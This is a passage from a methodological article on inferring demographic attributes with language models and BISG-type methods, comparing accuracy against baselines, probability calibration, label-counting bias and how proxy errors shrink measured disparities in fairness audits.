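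Claude scored 69% on gender, against a baseline of 54%, and 35% on political ideology in five categories, against a baseline of 31%. It did no better than the baseline on the other six attributes, which included age, education and religiosity.

### Why the results differ

A weighted F1 of 0.86 from chat histories and a gain of zero from single posts seem to support opposite conclusions about the method. They are easier to reconcile when both studies' results are expressed as accuracy and set against the same kind of baseline:

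| Text | Attribute | Accuracy (%) | Largest group (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One post | Race | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| One post | Gender | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| One post | Ideology | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Chat history | Gender | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| Chat history | Age bracket | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Chat history | Country | 81 | 43 | 38 |

The two studies hardly disagree on gender. Accuracy was higher for the chat histories, but two-thirds of the volunteers were men, so guessing "male" every time already scored 66%. The gain over the baseline was larger for single posts, so most of the apparent difference comes from the make-up of the two samples. The larger gain doesn't show that a post reveals more than a history, because the studies used different models and only Zaman and Garimella removed explicit statements.

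The amount of text matters more for other attributes. Llama correctly identified the country of 59% of users from the first 5% of each history, and of 81% from the full history. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 52% for age, but only from 73% to 76% for gender.

More text helps because revealing posts are rare. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts age and sex from long Reddit histories and records which posts support each prediction. For a typical user, the system cited about 3% of the posts. A model given only those posts inferred the attribute correctly 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts.

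If a share $q$ of a person's posts is revealing and these posts are scattered at random, the chance that a sample of $n$ posts includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 3%, that chance is 3% for a single post, 26% for 10 posts and 95% for 100. The calculation is rough because weak hints can also add up across posts that individually reveal little.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments on subjects other than politics. With a user's comments from one forum, its F1 score was 0.606, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses across all of the user's forums, the score rose to 0.799.

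The choice of people also matters. These Reddit users had won approval from fellow members of a conservative or Democratic forum, so they were committed partisans, and the model only had to choose between two parties. The YouGov panel included many moderates, and Claude had to choose among five ideologies. The four countries in the ChatGPT study differ in ways that show up in writing. Brazilians often write in Portuguese, for example, and the filter's instructions did not mention local places or prices. By contrast, Black and White Americans mostly write about the same country in the same language.

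### Formal writing by a teenager

Stereotypes about style can mislead newer models too, as Lee (2026) found in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three people had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand on a college biology final. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, a 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home and enough to eat, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the three answers to the three age and gender labels.

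Random matching would get a third of the labels right. The second column of figures shows how often each model gave the teenager's answer to one of the adults:

| Model | Labels correct (%) | Teenager labelled an adult (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 90 |

The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. They seem to have treated formal, hedged writing as a sign of maturity, even though a student writing for a teacher has reason to be formal. Reminding the models that people adapt their writing to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Telling them that the answers came from a community-college final lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from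 94% to 69%, perhaps because the model treated the setting as evidence of the writers' ages.

Much of the stronger models' success came from having labels to choose from. Lee also ran the test without labels, asking for an age or age range and counting a guess for the teenager as correct if it came within three years or the range included 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 33% of the time, Claude Fable 5 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol 17%. The other three models never succeeded. This version is closer to real use, because an auditor with a thousand anonymous users has no short list of exact ages to match them to.

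Three texts can't show how often models make this mistake, especially as these three run against the stereotype. Lee also didn't test human readers, who might have made the same guesses. The experiment shows that a model can make the same error repeatedly, so asking it again is a poor check, and asking it to explain itself is no better. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model, yet after seeing the right answers it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model.

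### Questions with no evidence

Text often contains almost no evidence of the writer's group, and the right response is then to abstain, or decline to choose a group. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using 212 ordinary questions, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before a cruise. They removed questions with explicit demographic clues and asked 18 models to infer the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city.

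GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. When models guessed, they mostly described a White, well-off, highly educated man in a city. GPT-4.1 Mini assigned a gender to 210 of the 212 questions and chose "male" for 157 of them. Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the ChatGPT study, assigned a gender to 169 and chose "male" for 105. Llama's errors on the chat histories may therefore result from defaulting to "male" as well as from what the women wrote.

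Panda and colleagues count every guess as an error. The topic provides a little evidence, since people who ask about cruises aren't a random sample of the population, but far too little to assign someone to a group. The prompt also told the models to infer the attributes, so the test doesn't show how often they would do so without being asked. But an auditor would give the same kind of instruction.

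Default guesses can spoil a comparison even if every other label is correct. Suppose a service has 500 male and 500 female users, and 200 of each write nothing that reveals their gender. A model that labels these 400 people as men and everyone else correctly produces a group of 700 "men", of whom 200 are women. If the model can answer "cannot tell", it produces two correct groups of 300. The 600 may differ from the 400 left out, but the auditor knows how many are missing.

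Panda and colleagues let models abstain simply by telling them to do so when the evidence was insufficient. Almost all guesses about gender and race disappeared. Guesses that the writer was highly educated persisted the most.

Without such an instruction, models may answer from whatever information remains. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, asked models to look up X accounts and describe their owners. Some of the researchers' own test accounts had been suspended and showed only a name and a picture, but the models still described the owners.

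### What to ask of an accuracy figure

An accuracy figure means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group in the same sample. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and o3 on 1,384 real users. They describe scores above 50% as well above chance, which would be 25% for four age groups. But one of those groups ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey the users came from was 33, so always answering "25 to 64" would probably have been right for at least half of the users. An F1 score should be compared with the F1 score of the same kind of constant guess. In the ChatGPT study, always guessing "male" gives an accuracy of 66% but a weighted F1 of 0.52.

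Even a clear gain over the baseline can come entirely from the larger groups, so the auditor also needs recall for each group and the number of people it is based on. The YouGov panel had only 17 Asian authors. They wrote many posts, but posts by the same person tend to be similar, so recall for Asian authors is much less certain than it would be if each post came from a different person. Precision for each group is also useful because it shows what share of the people predicted to be in the group actually belong to it.

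The last thing to ask for is the share of people for whom the model abstained, broken down by true group if possible. A model that answers for 240 of 1,000 people and gets 216 right is 90% accurate for those 240, but it correctly labelled only 22% of the sample. Abstentions may also depend on the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match any labels in 15 of Lee's sessions, and the prompt mentioned the community college in 12 of them. If a model abstains more often for one group than for another, dropping the unanswered cases changes who is being compared, just as dropping patients with no recorded race does.

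## Turning a model's answer into a trustworthy probability

A model may answer "White" for two voters while assigning that answer a probability near 1 for the first and only slightly above the alternatives for the second. An analyst who has only the answers must count both voters as fully White. Group probabilities preserve the difference, and the analyst can use them as weights when estimating each group's outcomes. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's probabilities for every category, instead of only its top answer, improves later regressions. But these numbers are only useful as probabilities if they are calibrated, and many of those that language models produce are not.

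### Where the number can come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. If the prompt asks for a single category, the analyst can read off the probabilities of the tokens that begin each category's name. Suppose they are 0.54 for "White" and 0.36 for "Black", and the other 0.10 is spread over tokens that don't correspond to a category. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives a 60% chance of White and a 40% chance of Black.

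Not every company lets its customers see these token probabilities. Among the commercial models Dasanaike tested, only OpenAI's returned them, and Gemini 3.0 Flash, the most accurate model in the main test, did not. Their quality also varies more than the models' accuracy would suggest. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 labelled almost the same share of Florida voters correctly. Yet GPT-4o's token probabilities had an average precision of 0.90 for Black voters, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.77 for BISG. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high when members of a group get higher probabilities than everyone else.)

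An analyst can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated in its stated confidence and badly calibrated in its token probabilities, or the reverse. Models also tend to repeat a few numbers, so the analyst can't separate the many people who all receive "95". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes combining the two methods by averaging the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the weighted average of 95 and 85 is 92. In one test, an analyst had to discard 39.7% of the examples to reach 98% accuracy on the rest using plain stated confidence,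 but only 28.1% using the averaged numbers.

The analyst can also ask the same question many times, with the temperature above 0 so that the answers vary, and use each answer's share as its probability. Seven answers of "Black" out of ten give a probability of 70%, though with only ten answers that figure could easily be off by 15 points. For a one-word answer at a temperature of 1, the shares estimate the token probabilities, which helps when the model's output doesn't include them. The shares also reproduce any overconfidence in those probabilities, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

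Published comparisons of these three methods disagree about which is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the methods are compared, even when the answers are the same. According to research cited in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the stated confidence of recent models trained with reinforcement learning is usually less well calibrated than their token probabilities.

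Dasanaike took probabilities from a separate classifier rather than from the model's own confidence. Gemini labelled a sample of names, and another program turned each name into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that similar names get similar lists. Dasanaike then trained a logistic classifier, a simple statistical model, to predict Gemini's label from the embedding. If Gemini labelled about 70% of a group of similar names "Black", the classifier gives a new name like them a probability of about 70%. These probabilities estimate how Gemini would label a name, so they reproduce its mistakes.

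### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average probability in each bin, $\bar p_b$, with the share of predictions that were correct, $\bar y_b$. The ECE averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of people, $n_b$, out of a total of $n$:

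$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 people. It gives 600 of the labels an average probability of 95%, but only 80% of them are right. It gives the other 400 an average of 60%, and 55% are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, so the probabilities are off by 11 percentage points on average.

On Florida voters, Dasanaike measured an expected calibration error of 0.16 for GPT-4o's token probabilities, 0.10 for BISG and 0.03 for the trained classifier. GPT-4o was overconfident. It labeled about 78% of these voters correctly, so an error of 0.16 implies an average confidence of around 94%.

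The classifier's low calibration error does not make it the best proxy. In a separate test, it labelled 72.7% of Florida names correctly, compared with 83.3% for Gemini. A proxy can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that gave every Florida voter a 60% chance of being White would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between any two voters.

The comparison is probably also unfair to BISG. Dasanaike's samples contain equal numbers of people from the four racial groups, while BISG's probabilities are meant for the real population, so even a flawless version of BISG would look miscalibrated on them. For the same reason, an analyst should adjust probabilities fitted to a balanced sample before applying them to a real electorate. If a voter with a particular name is equally likely to be White or Asian when the two groups are the same size, the odds become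 60 to 2 in an electorate that is 60% White and 2% Asian, and the chance that the voter is White is 97%.

### Surnames missing from the census tables

BISG's probabilities are weakest for people whose surnames the Census Bureau doesn't list. The 2020 tables cover 156,620 surnames and about 90% of the population. For everyone else, standard software uses the racial breakdown of the whole country in place of the surname's. The BISG estimate then depends only on the address, so each person receives the racial breakdown of their neighbourhood. In Florida and North Carolina this happens to 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of White voters.

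*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* presents embedding-powered BISG (eBISG), which handles surnames missing from the list. A neural network learns from the listed surnames how a name's embedding relates to its racial breakdown. It then estimates a breakdown for each unlisted surname from its resemblance to listed ones, and eBISG uses that estimate in the usual BISG formula. The probabilities for people with listed surnames don't change.

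A stronger version embeds the first, middle and last names together, so it can learn from combinations of names, which BIFSG's independence assumption rules out. But it has to learn from individuals whose race is known. Dasanaike and Imai trained it on two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, when each method estimated a group's share of the voters with unlisted surnames in a census tract, a small census area:

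| Group and state | BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Black, North Carolina | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Black, Florida | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

Surname embeddings alone help only a little, and most of the improvement comes from using full names. Across all voters, listed and unlisted, the gains are small. For example, the full-name version reduces the error for Hispanic voters in North Carolina from 4.5 points to 4.0. Dasanaike and Imai expect that version to perform worse outside the South, where names and populations differ from those in its training data.

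### From lists of names to probabilities

eBISG still needs a census table to learn from. There is none for Lebanon's religious sects, or for Korean and Chinese Americans as separate groups. List-powered BISG (ℓBISG), the method of Chasalow and colleagues, replaces the table with lists of typical surnames written by a language model.

For the Florida test, they asked Gemini for surnames in 13 prompts so that each list would cover different parts of its group. The Asian list, for example, came from four prompts: one about Chinese Americans, one about Indian Americans, one about Vietnamese and Filipino Americans, and one about Korean and Japanese Americans. They sent each prompt six times, asking for 300 surnames each time.

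Embeddings extend the lists to other names. For each list, a neural network estimates the probability that a name with a given embedding is on it. Chasalow and colleagues call this the list score. If "Hernandez" is on the Hispanic list and "Fernandez" isn't, "Fernandez" still gets a high score because the two names have similar embeddings.

A list score doesn't account for how rare a group is, so it isn't the probability that a person belongs to the group. Names like Lee get high Asian scores, even though most Florida voters named Lee aren't Asian. The Asian list contains the surnames of 39% of Florida's Asian voters and only about 5% of other voters. But other voters outnumber Asian voters by roughly 40 to 1, so just 17% of the voters with a surname on the list are Asian.

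To get from scores to probabilities, Chasalow and colleagues group names with similar scores into clusters (7,500 of them in Florida) and look at where the people in each cluster live. If a cluster is common wherever many Asian people live and rare elsewhere, its names are probably Asian, whatever the list says. For a cluster $b$ and a place $g$,

$$P(b \mid g) = \sum_r P(b \mid r)\,P(r \mid g).$$

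The analyst can count the left side, which is the share of the place's residents whose names are in the cluster. The census gives $P(r \mid g)$, each group's share of the place's residents. The only unknowns are the values of $P(b \mid r)$, the share of each group whose names are in the cluster, and each place provides one equation for them.

Suppose one town is 90% group A and 10% group B, and 3% of its residents have names in the cluster. A second town is 40% A and 60% B, and the figure there is 8%. If $x$ and $y$ are the shares of A and B with such names, then

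$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.03, \qquad 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.08.$$

The solution is $x = 2\%$ and $y = 12\%$. By Bayes' rule, someone in the first town with a name in the cluster has a $0.1 \times 0.12 / 0.03 = 40\%$ chance of belonging to B. In the second town, someone with such a name has a $0.6 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 90\%$ chance.

With two towns that were both 70% A, the two equations would have the same left side and nobody could solve for $x$ and $y$. The general requirement is a rank condition. Write the group shares as a matrix $M$, with a row for each place and a column for each group. $M$ must have full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many places as groups, and it fails if, say, one group's share is exactly half of another's everywhere. Real data have far more places than groups, so the equations don't agree exactly. Chasalow and colleagues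 find the best fit by weighted least squares:

$$\hat\phi_b = (M^\top W M)^{-1} M^\top W \hat\rho_b,$$

where $\hat\rho_b$ holds the cluster's observed share in each place, $\hat\phi_b$ its estimated share in each group, and $W$ gives more weight to places with more people in the data.

ℓBISG assumes that, within a group, each cluster of names is equally common everywhere. BISG makes the stronger assumption that each surname is equally common everywhere. If Hispanic people in one county have mostly Mexican surnames and those in another have mostly Cuban ones, BISG's assumption fails, but ℓBISG's can still hold if both kinds of surname are in the same cluster.

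Chasalow and colleagues tested ℓBISG on a million randomly chosen voters in each of two states. The table gives the average precision for each group:

| Group | BISG, Florida | ℓBISG, Florida | BISG, North Carolina | ℓBISG, North Carolina |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Black | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Asian | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

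ℓBISG nearly matches BISG for White voters but is much worse for Asian voters. The poor Asian list is a likely cause, since 64% of the people with a surname on a list built from census tables were Asian, against 17% for Gemini's list. Calibration was similar for the two methods, except for Hispanic voters in Florida.

Chasalow and colleagues also tried a simpler method, asking gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to state the probability of each group for every surname. They combined its answers with the same census data on places. These probabilities ranked people better than ℓBISG's for most groups in the two states. For Asian voters in Florida, average precision was 0.43, compared with 0.26 for ℓBISG. But for Black voters the ECE was about twice as high as ℓBISG's, at 0.040 against 0.020 in Florida and 0.074 against 0.033 in North Carolina. The stated probabilities also gave worse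 estimates of the share of Black voters in each Florida county who were registered Democrats, typically off by 7.5 points, compared with 4.4 for ℓBISG. For Asian voters, they gave better estimates than ℓBISG.

In Lebanon, ℓBISG's average precision ranged from 0.55 for Greek Catholics to 0.98 for Shia voters. This test was easier than real use would be, because Chasalow and colleagues calculated each sect's share of every town and village from the voter file, which an analyst without recorded sects could not do. They used the voter file because Lebanon has had no census since 1932.

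An extension of the method estimates the missing shares from the lists. It counts how many people in a county have names on each list and scales the counts up for group members whose names are on no list. This works only if hardly anyone outside a group has a name on its list. Chasalow and colleagues tried the extension on the 1900 US census, using only the total Asian population of each county to separate Chinese from Japanese residents. The estimated county shares correlated at 0.96 with the true ones.

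The same test shows how a low ECE can mislead. The ECE over all 76 million records was about 0.001, because nearly everyone correctly received a near-zero probability of being Chinese or Japanese. But of the people given about a 97% chance of being Japanese, only 73% were.

### Head counts from labels

Even perfect probabilities can give wrong totals if an analyst labels each person with their most probable group. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, all 100 are labeled White. Adding up the probabilities gives the right totals, 60 White and 40 Black. In Florida, labeling people this way produced the 5.8-point overstatement of the White share that Chasalow and colleagues found. It also understated the Black share by 2.2 points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 0.8 points.

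Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, studied a voter file sold by the data company TargetSmart, which campaigns and researchers use widely. It contains both probabilities and labels. For 6.4 million North Carolina voters, they compared both with self-reported race. The table shows how far each head count was from the self-reported number, as a percentage of that number:

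| Group | Adding up probabilities | Counting labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | −16.3 | −28.2 |
| Asian | +10.8 | −20.1 |
| Native American | +64.4 | −32.8 |

The labels missed more than 400,000 of 1.45 million Black voters. Miscalibrated probabilities account for 16.3 points of the 28.2% shortfall, and labelling accounts for the other 11.9. For Asian voters the two errors partly cancelled out, so better calibration alone would probably have made the label count less accurate. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels also gave a lower share of voters of colour than the probabilities did.

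Dong and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are calibrated, labelling can inflate a group's share by at most the average probability that the model gives to wrong groups. In the example of 100 people, that average is 48%, and labelling inflates the White share by 40 points. Inflation is guaranteed to be zero only if the model makes no errors.

Some tasks need labels anyway, such as deciding who receives a letter. Dong and colleagues compared four ways to assign them in North Carolina. The last column adds up the errors in all the groups' shares of the electorate:

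| Rule | Labels correct (%) | Total error in shares (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most probable group | 84.4 | 15.0 |
| Only if at least 80% probable | 92.8 | 35.2 |
| Random draw from the probabilities | 77.6 | 7.4 |
| Matching the summed probabilities | 84.1 | 7.4 |

The 80% threshold looks accurate because it leaves the hardest 32% of voters unlabelled, but it distorts the shares most. The matching rule chooses everyone's labels together so that each group's total equals its summed probabilities, while losing as little expected accuracy as possible. If two people each have a 50% chance of being Black, it would label one as Black and the other as not. Matching halves the error in the shares and loses only 0.3 points of accuracy. The remaining 7.4 points of error in the shares come from the probabilities themselves. Matched labels are still wrong for about one voter in six, so matching improves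 the totals but doesn't correct comparisons between groups.

### Calibration within subgroups

Probabilities can be calibrated for a whole population but wrong for every part of it. Suppose a model gives each of 200 people a 70% chance of belonging to group B, and 140 of them do. 100 of these people live in a rich neighbourhood, where 50 belong to B, and the other 100 live in a poor one, where 90 do. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 70 members of B in each neighbourhood, which is 20 too many in the rich one and 20 too few in the poor one.

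BISG has errors of this kind. Among voters with unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai found that its probabilities were least accurate for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest areas and for White voters in the poorest. eBISG weakened this pattern. Hard labels can make such errors worse. In North Carolina, Dong and colleagues found that these labels exaggerated the White majority most in heavily White counties.

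The best-calibrated method can also depend on the subgroup. When Dasanaike and Imai looked at all voters, the full-name version of eBISG was best calibrated for every racial group. Among voters with unlisted surnames, however, BIFSG was better calibrated for Black voters. They play this down because few researchers would study only people with unlisted surnames. But such people are more common in immigrant communities, so a study that compares neighbourhoods or countries of origin may depend heavily on them.

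An analyst who plans to compare outcomes by income, region or sex should therefore use a validation sample to check calibration within each of those strata. If a bin contains 100 people and 70% of them belong to the group, the margin of error on that share is about nine points, and cutting it to three takes about 900 people. With a smaller sample, it is better to skip the bins and compare each stratum's average probability with its true share of group members. That comparison would have exposed the problem in the example, where the average probability was 70% in both neighbourhoods but the true shares were 50% and 90%. It can miss errors that cancel out within a stratum. Even probabilities that pass every such check can give the wrong gap between groups if the remaining errors are related to the outcome.

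## How closely the proxy must track the true attribute

The measured gap is easiest to analyse when the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group. The invented lender met this condition because it approved mislabelled applicants at the same rate as the rest of their true group. Real proxies often violate this condition, but when it holds, a short derivation gives the exact size of the measured gap.

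### The retention factor

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the true average outcomes of the two groups. The people labelled B are a mixture of both. The share of them who really belong to B is the positive predictive value (PPV), which is another name for precision. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A. Because the errors are unrelated to the outcome, each labelled group's average is a weighted average of the two true ones:

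$$\text{labelled A: } \text{NPV}\,\mu_A + (1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_B, \qquad \text{labelled B: } \text{PPV}\,\mu_B + (1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_A.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

The first bracket is the retention factor, the share of the true gap that remains when the proxy defines the groups. The lender's proxy has a PPV of 140/180 (77.8%) and an NPV of 760/820 (92.7%), so its retention factor is 0.705, which accounts for the 14-point gap measured earlier.

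Chasalow and colleagues prove this result for people in a single place who each receive their most probable label. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, express the result as a limit on the error. The measured gap differs from the true gap by at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two rates of wrong labels, $1-\text{PPV}$ and $1-\text{NPV}$.

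A perfect proxy has a retention factor of 1, and random labels have a factor of 0. A proxy with a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the true gap without reversing it, and it shows no gap where none exists. So if the assumption holds, a measured gap too large to be chance is real, and the true gap is probably larger. A measured gap near zero is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, because a proxy with a factor of 0.1 would turn a 20-point gap into a 2-point one.

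Zhu and colleagues advise trusting a gap estimated with a proxy only if the proxy is accurate and the true gap is small. The second condition is of limited help. It keeps the error small in percentage points, but the proxy still shrinks a small gap by the same fraction as a large one, and what remains is harder to distinguish from chance.

A retention factor below 1 matters less when an analyst only wants to know which of two decision systems has the larger gap. With two groups and labeling errors unrelated to the outcome, the same labels shrink both systems' gaps by the same factor, so only chance could reverse their order. Zhu and colleagues found a reversal when they used surnames to predict race in COMPAS, a dataset on US criminal defendants. One type of model looked fairer than another when it was actually less fair, and true disparities above 0.10 could appear as 0.02.

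### From retention to correlation

The retention factor is closely related to the correlation between the proxy and the true attribute. Let $G$ be 1 for true members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and let $L$ be 1 for people labelled B and 0 for everyone else. The base rate is $\pi$, and the share of people labelled B is $\lambda$.

True members of B make up a share PPV of the people labelled B and $1-\text{NPV}$ of the people labelled A. The difference between those shares is the retention factor. It is also the slope from a regression of $G$ on $L$, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of $L$. The correlation $r$ is the same covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Therefore

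$$\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1 = \frac{\text{Cov}(G,L)}{\text{Var}(L)} = r\,\frac{\text{SD}(G)}{\text{SD}(L)} = r\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}}.$$

If the proxy labels the right number of people as B, then $\lambda = \pi$ and the retention factor equals $r$. When B is a minority group, the retention factor is usually below $r$ if the proxy labels too many people as B, and above $r$ if it labels too few. The lender's proxy labels 180 people as B instead of 200, so its retention factor of 0.705 is higher than its correlation of 0.677. The altered version labels exactly 200, so its retention factor equals its correlation of 0.625, which explains its measured gap of 12.5 points.

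An analyst who knows only the sensitivity $s$, the specificity $c$ and the base rate can calculate both numbers:

$$\lambda = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c), \qquad r = (s + c - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}}.$$

Multiplying $r$ by the same square root again gives the retention factor.

### Three proxies compared

The table shows the results of these formulas for three invented proxies. The last row gives the number of people needed to detect the gap with each proxy, divided by the number needed with the true groups.

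| | Good proxy | Weak proxy | Rare group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 74% | 97.6% |
| PPV | 66.7% | 38.5% | 44.9% |
| NPV | 94.7% | 86.5% | 99.6% |
| Correlation, $r$ | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Retention factor | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| A 10-point gap appears as | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| People needed, $1/r^2$ | 2.3× | 13× | 2.9× |

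Accuracy poorly predicts how much of the gap a proxy retains. The rare-group proxy is right for 97.6% of people but retains less than half of the gap. Of 10,000 people, 200 belong to the rare group. The proxy correctly labels 160 of them but also labels 196 people from the majority as members, so most of the people it labels as members are wrongly labelled. The weak proxy is less accurate than labelling everyone A, which would be right for 80% of people, but it retains a quarter of the gap.

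For a rare group, a small change in specificity can greatly change how much of the gap the proxy retains. If the rare-group proxy's specificity fell from 98% to 96%, its accuracy would drop by only two points, but its retention factor would fall from 0.45 to 0.29. A proxy that works well in one population can also work badly in another. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the good proxy would retain only 14% of the gap in a population where the group's base rate was 2%.

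The formula also applies to a language model's labels. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, Llama's gender labels have a retention factor of 0.55 and a correlation of 0.49, excluding users for whom it gave no usable answer. If Llama's errors were unrelated to the quality of service, a 10-point difference between how well a chatbot served men and women would have appeared as 5.5 points.

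### The cost in sample size

A smaller measured gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, $k$ the retention factor, $n$ the number of people and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. The difference between the two labelled groups' averages has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\lambda)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda(1-\lambda)}.$$

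Dividing the measured gap, $k\Delta$, by the square root of this variance shows how far the gap stands out from chance. Replacing $k$ with its formula in terms of $r$ removes $\lambda$:

$$z = \frac{k\Delta\sqrt{n\lambda(1-\lambda)}}{\sigma} = \frac{r\Delta\sqrt{n\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma}.$$

With the true groups, $r$ is 1. A proxy therefore needs $1/r^2$ times as many people to reach the same $z$. This is approximate because mixing the groups slightly raises the spread of outcomes within each labelled group, but it is close when the gap between groups is small compared with the differences between individuals.

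An analyst needs an expected $z$ of about 2.8 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the outcome is a yes-or-no decision that goes each way about half the time, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. With a base rate of 20%, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 1,200 people if the analyst knows the true groups, 2,900 with the good proxy and 16,000 with the weak one. For the rare group, it takes 10,000 people with the true groups and 29,000 with the proxy.

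A larger sample makes the gap easier to detect but doesn't correct the underestimate. With a million people, the good proxy would still give an estimate of 6.1 points for a true gap of 10, only very precisely.

A proxy with a high threshold for assigning labels can do the reverse, keeping most of the gap but making it hard to detect. Suppose a group's base rate is 20% and a proxy labels only the most obvious tenth of its members and nobody else. The PPV is 100% and the retention factor is 0.82, better than the good proxy's. But the correlation is only 0.29, because the labelled group is so small, and the analyst needs 12 times as many people as with the true groups.

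Any simplification of a variable causes a similar loss of information. In an example from *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measures of sex and gender in health research, splitting a continuous measure at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. A normally distributed measure has a correlation of about 0.80 with its own median split, and $0.80^2$ is 0.64, so the split leaves 64% of the information.

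### Averaging by probability or regressing on it

The most obvious way to use group probabilities is the weighted estimate that Chen and colleagues define, but it can shrink the gap even more than hard labels do. Suppose the probabilities $p$ are calibrated and, as before, tell us nothing about the outcome beyond what the true group does. The average outcome of people with probability $p$ is then a mixture of the two groups' averages:

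$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p] = \mu_A + (\mu_B - \mu_A)\,p.$$

The difference between the two weighted averages simplifies to the covariance of $p$ and $Y$ divided by $\pi(1-\pi)$. By the equation above, that covariance is $(\mu_B-\mu_A)\,\text{Var}(p)$. Calibration also makes the covariance of $p$ and $G$ equal to $\text{Var}(p)$, so the squared correlation between the probability and true membership is $\text{Var}(p)/\pi(1-\pi)$. Hence

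$$\text{weighted gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(p,Y)}{\pi(1-\pi)} = (\mu_B - \mu_A)\,\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)} = r^2\,(\mu_B - \mu_A).$$

The weighted averages keep only $r^2$ of the gap. Regressing the outcome on the probability divides the same covariance by $\text{Var}(p)$ instead, which gives

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(p,Y)}{\text{Var}(p)} = \mu_B - \mu_A.$$

The regression recovers the whole gap.

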